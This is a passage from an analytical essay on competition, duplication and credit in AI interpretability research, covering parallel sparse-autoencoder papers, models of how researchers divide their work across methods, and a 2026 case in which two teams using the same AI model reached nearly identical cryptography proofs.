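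The structural biology data complicate the argument about disclosure. Scientists who compete for priority want to announce a result early, but they may also want to keep the underlying data from competitors. In an appendix to *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein write that structural biologists preferred to delay releasing their data as long as possible, which prompted a change of policy in 1998. In their survey, 80% said that they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication. The consortia, which cared less about priority, deposited structures more than a year sooner on average. Much of that difference is because they often wrote no paper, but the consortia still show that a field can get quick disclosure by making it part of the job.

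### Dates, contacts and later faults

| Case | Gap | Already public | Known contact before publication | Fault or limit noted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens and *Jump to Conclusions*, March 2023 | a few days at most | the logit lens | none | none that haste would explain |
| ActAdd and ITI, May–June 2023 | one month | optimised steering vectors | none between the teams, but both consulted Olah and Nanda | ActAdd was inconsistent across behaviours |
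| SAEs on language models, September–October 2023 | 19 days | Conjecture's report, forum posts, an Anthropic note | each team commented on the other's work | no test against simple methods on practical tasks |
| Task and function vectors, October 2023 | days | work on steering and in-context learning | none | one vector may miss part of a task |
| ProLU and gated SAEs, April 2024 | 2 days | a remark on thresholds in Anthropic's notes | unclear | better reconstruction was a poor guide to usefulness |
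| SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, May–June 2024 | 16 days | the 2023 papers, Anthropic's scaling study | OpenAI consulted Anthropic researchers | none that haste would explain |
| Matryoshka SAEs, December 2024 | same month | Matryoshka representation learning | overlapping colleagues | none |
| Critical tests of SAEs, January 2025 | probably 2–3 days | Gemma Scope, earlier SAE work | some shared advice and code | AxBench relied partly on poor labels |
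| Directions for emergent misalignment, mid-2025 | same summer | Betley's finding | OpenAI consulted authors of related work | OpenAI chose and tested its main feature partly on the same models |
| Inoculation prompting, October 2025 | none, by agreement | Betley's educational control | yes | a changed prompt may explain part of the effect |

The short gaps between papers are weak evidence that teams hurried. In nearly every case the second team must have been close to finishing when the first published, so the first paper can't have shaped most of the second team's experiments. It could still have led them to skip a final check or submit a week sooner.

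Conference deadlines could also explain some of the clustering, since a deadline can make authors hurry even if they have no rival. ICML, a major machine learning conference, had a full-paper deadline of 28 January in 2026. If the 2025 deadline was around the same date, it would help explain why three groups released papers criticizing SAEs in late January 2025.

More time might have prevented the training faults in Conjecture's interim report of December 2022 and some of the faults in the table. But Conjecture hurried to share its work, and there is no sign that it was trying to beat Anthropic.

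The lack of comparisons between SAEs and simple baselines did more damage, because researchers didn't learn until 2025 how badly SAEs performed against them. The comparisons were probably missing because researchers in the field were mainly asking whether they could interpret the features, and didn't yet expect each other to show that the features were useful. Haste is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic had worked on dictionary learning for at least ten months before its October 2023 paper and had time for such a test.

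The critical papers could have had the weakness that Tiokhin's model predicts for negative results, because a poorly chosen SAE feature will lose to almost any baseline. But Wu and colleagues also tested better-chosen features in AxBench, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that would favour SAEs. Neither study looks like a rushed attempt to get a negative result.

There is some evidence that researchers withheld work, but little that they did so to win a race. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned similar work only after Conjecture and Taggart had posted theirs. But Anthropic had not yet reached a conclusion about autoencoders, and ordinary checking and writing could explain the six weeks between Taggart's post and OpenAI's paper.

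Commercial ownership had clearer effects. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers had no public version for almost six months. Outsiders also couldn't directly check the SAE studies of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, because the models were proprietary. OpenAI's web announcement didn't mention Anthropic, which could reflect commercial rivalry or the fact that the text was short and written for general readers.

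This evidence does not settle whether competition lowered the quality of the work. Publication dates don't explain why teams published when they did, and the field has no equivalent of the structural genomics consortia to use as a comparison. A fair comparison would need similarly important interpretability projects whose teams expected no rival, and a measure of quality that applies to every project. The cases were also selected because their dates coincided, and structural biology shows that such coincidences reveal little about quality. Code histories and dated training logs would at least show how long each team worked and which checks it dropped.

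The researchers' statements are mostly friendly, such as DeepMind's thanks to Taggart and the remark that the two SAE teams of 2023 were pleasantly surprised by each other's work. In these statements, the researchers don't mention hurry or fear of being scooped, but they have little reason to admit to either in an acknowledgement or announcement.

### Making second place cheaper

Several habits of the field reduce what a team loses by finishing second. One is publishing interim results, which lets a team establish its contribution before it has a full paper. Sharkey's team, for example, received credit in Anthropic's 2023 paper even though the team's early results were inconclusive. But readers may take tentative numbers too seriously, as Sharkey thought they had.

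Anthropic's regular research notes serve a similar purpose. A laboratory can put a small idea on record without developing it, and others can take it further, as Dunefsky and colleagues did with transcoders. Asking a rival for comments before publication requires more trust, because the rival sees the result early. Several of these teams did so, whereas most structural biologists rarely show unpublished findings to outsiders.

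The two inoculation prompting teams coordinated most closely, agreeing on a name and a release date so that neither would come second. Such an agreement removes the reason to hurry at the end, but only if the teams find each other in time and trust each other to keep to the date. It also may not divide the credit equally. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that a well-known laboratory received 65% of the citations to the two papers when it published before a little-known one, while a little-known laboratory that published first received only 46%. If readers of machine learning papers behave the same way, the better-known team will get more of the credit even when both publish on the same day.

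Conference rules on concurrent work can protect the second team. Under the 2026 reviewer guide of ICLR, another major machine learning conference, papers count as contemporaneous if they appeared at a peer-reviewed venue within about two months of the submission deadline. Since the deadline was 24 September 2025, authors didn't have to compare their work with anything published on or after 24 July. arXiv doesn't count as a peer-reviewed venue, so they also didn't have to compare their work with papers that had appeared only there.

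That second provision matters more here because nearly all of the papers first appeared as preprints, forum posts or company web pages, and a preprint can take months to get through peer review. Under the ICLR rule, a team whose rival released a preprint in March could still submit in September without a comparison if no peer-reviewed version had appeared before late July. A study that a laboratory publishes only on its own website would never require a comparison. This gives the second team time to finish carefully, but it also lets authors leave out the comparison that would show readers which method works better.

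ICML's 2026 instructions put more weight on explaining the overlap. Reviewers must consider whether a paper places itself properly in the "prior/concurrent literature" and makes clear how it differs. They may not use a submission's ideas, code or results in their own work until these become public, which addresses the fear of being scooped by a reviewer. The instructions also say originality doesn't require an entirely new method, so a second team can still make a case for its paper if it has tested a known idea better or explained it more fully.

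## What a second team adds, and what it costs

Rules that protect a second team's paper are worth having only if the paper adds something. A second team can raise the chance that someone solves the problem, catch errors the first team missed, try a different design, or release tools the first team keeps private. But its researchers could have worked on something else.

### A better chance of success

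If two independent teams each have a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 51% (1 − 0.7²). The pairs of papers from 2022 to 2025 can't show how large this benefit is, because a list of simultaneous discoveries includes only problems that both teams solved and leaves out those that one team solved and another gave up on.

In these pairs, having a second team usually saved very little time. In 2023, the open project's sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper gave other researchers good evidence that SAEs work on real language models 19 days before Anthropic's did. Most of the other gaps were shorter. If the second teams' work was worthwhile, it was mainly for other reasons.

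### How often both teams miss a flaw

Suppose that a piece of research has a serious flaw, and that any team working on it would miss the flaw with probability 0.4. Two independent teams both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the teams tend to miss the same things, the probability is

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

where q is 0.4 and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent teams to 1 for teams that always miss the same flaws. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. The second team now lowers the risk from 40% to 28% instead of 16%, so half of its value as a check has gone.

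A correlation of 0.5 could arise if 50 of 100 possible flaws are in something both teams use, such as a dataset, where whatever one team misses, the other misses too. Both teams miss 20 of these. The other 50 are in parts that each team built for itself, and both teams miss 8 of those (16%), for a total of 28 flaws that both miss.

| Number of teams | All miss the flaw, nothing shared | All miss the flaw, half of the flaws in shared parts |
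|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 23% |
| 5 | 1% | 21% |

The figure in the last column never falls below 20%, however many teams join. Adding one team that uses a different dataset would help more than adding ten that use the same one.

Nobody has measured the correlation between interpretability teams, but relying on a common source raises it, because the teams inherit the same assumptions. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave both SAE teams of 2023 the idea that a model stores features as overlapping directions. In April 2024 a researcher at Anthropic wrote that this hypothesis may very well turn out to be false. He compared it to caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a substance that flows between objects. Sadi Carnot used that theory to work out principles of heat engines that physicists still accept. If the superposition hypothesis also turns out to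 be false, some of the SAE work may survive, but agreement between ten SAE teams would not have revealed the error.

Shared methods have a similar effect. Every group that trained SAEs with an L1 penalty got coefficients that were too small, so comparing one group's features with another's would not have revealed the problem. A shared evaluation is worse, because it can make two faulty results seem to confirm each other. Both teams in 2023 used versions of OpenAI's automated interpretability test. Researchers at Bristol later found that this test often gives similar scores to features from trained networks and features from random ones.

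Two results that agree are stronger evidence when the teams reached them differently. For example, DeepMind and OpenAI both tested shrinkage in 2024 but corrected the coefficients in different ways, so a mistake in one test would probably not have affected the other.

### Different designs and open tools

A second team rarely repeats the first team's experiment exactly, and the differences can be more useful than the repetition. In 2023, one study of SAEs used a one-layer model with a huge amount of data, and another used a deeper model with much less. Together they gave a better picture of SAEs than either could have given alone. One laboratory could have run both studies, but a team that has spent months on one design has little reason to start again with another.

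Duplication also gave outsiders software they could use, though the work was redundant for companies that already had such software. Conjecture kept its SAE code private, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith had to write their own, which they then published. Neel Nanda's replication of Anthropic's main experiment likewise gave other researchers working code and trained SAEs.

However, once open tools exist, most researchers stop building their own, which has the drawback that separate studies rely on the same tools. Several of the critical studies of early 2025, for example, relied on Gemma Scope.

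### Credit as a way of dividing the work

If a second team on the same method adds little, it may do more good on a different one. Philosophers of science have asked how a community could get its members to spread out across methods without anyone giving orders. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists working out the structure of an important molecule, who could either use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. They all used X-rays because they agreed that X-rays gave any one person the better chance, but only guesswork could have found the answer.

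In one version of his model, the chance that method i succeeds with n people working on it is

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the most the method could ever offer and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. With N people in total and p₁ larger than p₂, the best number to assign to the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

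as long as this is less than N. Take 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2. The formula gives about 11 people for X-rays, which leaves 9 for guesswork.

Kitcher then supposed that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance. The first to switch to guesswork has a 5.4% chance, since nobody else is using that method. Chemists keep switching until nobody would gain by it, which happens when 6 have switched.

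| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Guesswork | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| Everyone tries to win the prize | 14 | 6 | 68% |
| Best possible division | 11 | 9 | 70% |

So ambition can bring a community close to the best division of researchers among methods, even though nobody intends it. But this can fail when a method needs several people before it has any real chance, because one person who switches gains nothing. A large community can then stay stuck on a single method. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once.

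Kitcher himself raised the objection that the chemists would need to know each method's odds of success and how many colleagues are using it. He answered that scientists have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded, and that the model only replaces this sense with numbers. His answer is less convincing for interpretability. In 2022 nobody could have sensibly estimated the odds that SAEs would work, and Conjecture learned only from a comment under its own report that Anthropic was working on them.

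Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used a similar argument to explain why scientists give so much credit to whoever makes a discovery first and so little to anyone who comes close. He argued that this custom sends resources where they do society the most good, and that it works especially well when any success after the first adds little benefit. In that case, rewarding a second solution would only attract people to a problem that already has enough people working on it.

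*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this argument assumes the first result is right. If many findings fail to replicate, a second team's work is valuable, and the priority rule discourages it. In the calculation about flaws, if the first team would miss a serious flaw 40% of the time, an independent second team removes more than half of that risk, but if the first result is certain, there is no risk to remove. Interpretability papers are much closer to the first case, so the usual argument for rewarding only the winner is weak there.

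### When everyone hears the first result

Even researchers with the right incentives may all abandon a good idea if they all see the same discouraging results. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to study how sharing experimental results affects what a community comes to believe. In some conditions, communities were more reliable when their members knew less about each other's results, but the more reliable communities took longer to reach a conclusion. Zollman (2009) used the history of peptic ulcer research to show why a community needs diverse approaches, and suggested that limiting the information scientists receive is one way to preserve that diversity.

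Suppose the better of two methods has a 20% chance of giving a disappointing first trial. If one group runs the trial and everyone else hears about it, the whole field may abandon the method one time in five. If five groups each run a trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all five are disappointed is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but this takes five trials instead of one.

The effect may not be general, though. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) argues that only findings that hold across different versions of such models should guide advice to real scientists. Advice to communicate less doesn't meet that standard and is usually bad.

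The history of SAEs could fit Zollman's account, except that the early news was good rather than bad. When Conjecture published its toy result in December 2022, Anthropic was trying several kinds of dictionary learning. By the middle of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were all improving SAEs. Conjecture's openness may have both sped up the search and narrowed it. But SAEs also had the practical advantage of handling billions of activations, so Anthropic might have settled on them without any outside news. Open discussion clearly helped later, when several groups' negative results reached the whole field within weeks.

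### Fifty positions

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability in which researchers try to work out a model's internal computations in detail. Seventeen of them were at Anthropic, which had hired ten people for its team in 2023.

In a field that small, duplication takes time away from other work. If five people spend six months on a result that another team is about to publish, they use 2.5 person-years, or 5% of what 50 people can do in a year. The 5% figure overstates the loss if their experiment differs usefully from the other team's. It may also overstate their share of the field's labour, because a count of full-time positions leaves out students and volunteers, who did much of the public work on SAEs.

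A third of those positions were in one company, so its managers also decided much of the division of labour. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) makes this point in general terms, arguing against Kitcher that institutions help to distribute researchers, so the result doesn't depend only on individuals following their own interests. The same April 2024 notes show Anthropic doing this on a small scale. Most of its interpretability staff worked on existing models, but it was setting up a smaller group to look for model designs that would be easier to interpret. It also described a way of training SAEs that takes into account how features affect a model's output. The team had only tried this briefly on a one-layer model, and the features seemed about as good as its usual ones. Anthropic didn't expect to return to the idea for some months and suggested that someone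 else might like to pursue it. Notes like these take little effort to write and help other teams avoid duplicating work.

### Did too many people work on SAEs?

The best-known complaint about crowding came from DeepMind's interpretability group, which had contributed to it by designing two of the main SAE variants of 2024. In March 2025, after its own negative results, the group suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

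Defenders answered that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, not for detecting known ones. If they are right, the negative results are weak evidence about whether too many people in the field were working on SAEs.

It's also easier to call an investment excessive once the results are known. At the end of 2023, two teams had good evidence that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons, and nobody had shown that SAEs did badly in practice. Under Kitcher's model, most people would also have worked on the method that looked best. In the example with 20 chemists, however, a twelfth person on the better method raises its chance of success by one percentage point, while the first person on the other method adds more than five.

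The complaint therefore applies more strongly to the later refinements than to the original work. In 2024 several groups refined closely related activation functions, while hardly anyone compared SAEs with simple baselines on practical tasks. If even one of those groups had made that comparison instead, the disappointing results might have come a year earlier.

### The same AI model on both sides

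AI can now undermine two teams' claim to have thought of their results separately, even if they had no common staff, code or contact. In July 2026, Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, solved the same open problem in quantum cryptography as two professors, Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and Amit Sahai of UCLA. Both sides used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, they submitted their preprints to arXiv three hours and 18 minutes apart.

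In unclonable encryption, a sender hides one bit, 0 or 1, in a quantum state. An attacker who doesn't have the key may split the state between two people, Bob and Charlie, who then receive the key but can't talk to each other. They win if both name the right bit. They can always win half the time by agreeing on a guess beforehand, and a good scheme keeps their chance of winning very close to half. Earlier schemes were inefficient, had weaker security or relied on extra assumptions.

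In both new papers, the key is a randomly chosen combination of standard measurements, known as Pauli measurements, on n quantum bits. The sender prepares a random state for which that combined measurement gives +1 if the message is 0 and −1 if it is 1. If there are K possible keys, the bounds in both papers have the form

P(Bob and Charlie both succeed) ≤ ½ + ½√(2ⁿ/K)

*Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) allows 4ⁿ − 1 keys, and *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth and Sahai, 2026) allows about half as many. For n = 10, their limits are 51.6% and 52.2%, respectively.

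Ragavan called the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical". He found one real difference, in the proof of a lemma. He used the pattern of which Pauli measurements commute, while Ananth and Sahai used the fact that these measurements are orthogonal to each other. The three have since merged their papers and kept both arguments.

The teams used the model quite differently. Ragavan checked on it every two hours, steered it away from complicated methods that gave weak bounds, and had a complete proof by the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system developed at UCLA to help models propose and criticise solutions. Both procedures led to nearly the same proof, which suggests that the model or the problem allowed little variation.

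By the usual tests, the teams look fairly independent. Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month, but the teams had no authors in common. They learned of the overlap only on the day they submitted, when a student of Ananth's, also a friend of Ragavan's, recognised it. The merged paper describes their conversations with the model as "concurrent and independent". The usual tests don't cover whether one AI model supplied the main ideas to both teams.

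A third team, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026), came up with the general approach in *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* themselves, starting in May, and used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 for help with parts of the research. They studied the same set of keys as Ragavan and proved only partial security for it, but they also found things the other teams had not, including that no proof can succeed if it considers only how often Bob and Charlie are each right. An attacker can toss a coin to decide whether Bob or Charlie gets the whole state, while the other guesses. Each is then right 75% of the time, although they are both right only 50% of the time.

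The third team also proved a lower limit on how well Bob and Charlie can do in a closely related game. Ragavan's upper limit also applies to that game, so for n = 10 their best chance of winning is between about 51.1% and 51.6%. The third team's incomplete answer therefore added more to Ragavan's proof than a nearly identical proof could have. The projects differed in many ways, so we can't attribute this to the choice of AI model alone.

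Two teams that use the same language model run less risk in mathematics than in most fields. Ragavan released a version of the main security proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The same family of models wrote the Lean code, but the checker doesn't depend on them, so people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Interpretability has no such checker. Language models have already been used there to describe features, write test examples and grade the results, and two teams that use the same model for all three will overlook the same things.

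### Who gets the credit?

Both preprints credited the model with the main ideas, while the researchers took responsibility for correctness. A table in the merged paper lists AI as contributing to the approach, proof, writing and checking, but not to the choice of question.

The origin of the scheme was harder to settle. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered seeing it somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators, including Botteron, had published a very similar one earlier in the year. Ananth and Sahai wrote that Broadbent's group had conceived the construction first. Ragavan called his own scheme only "very similar" to the earlier one, which used a much smaller, special set of keys. Using a model carries a risk closely parallel to Merton's cryptomnesia, in which a scientist mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. A researcher can't easily tell whether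 a model's suggestion is new or comes from a paper in its training data, and the model may give no source.

Broadbent told Scientific American that the approach was obvious in hindsight and it felt as though the field had handed over the answer "on a silver platter". She also worried about "haves and have-nots". Outside organisations had supported Ragavan's subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, whereas Botteron's team worked partly with free versions. Ananth had expected the overlap, because anyone could ask the same model the same question. If that becomes normal, a three-hour lead will be very weak evidence of who contributed what, and a team will need a different question or method to add something.
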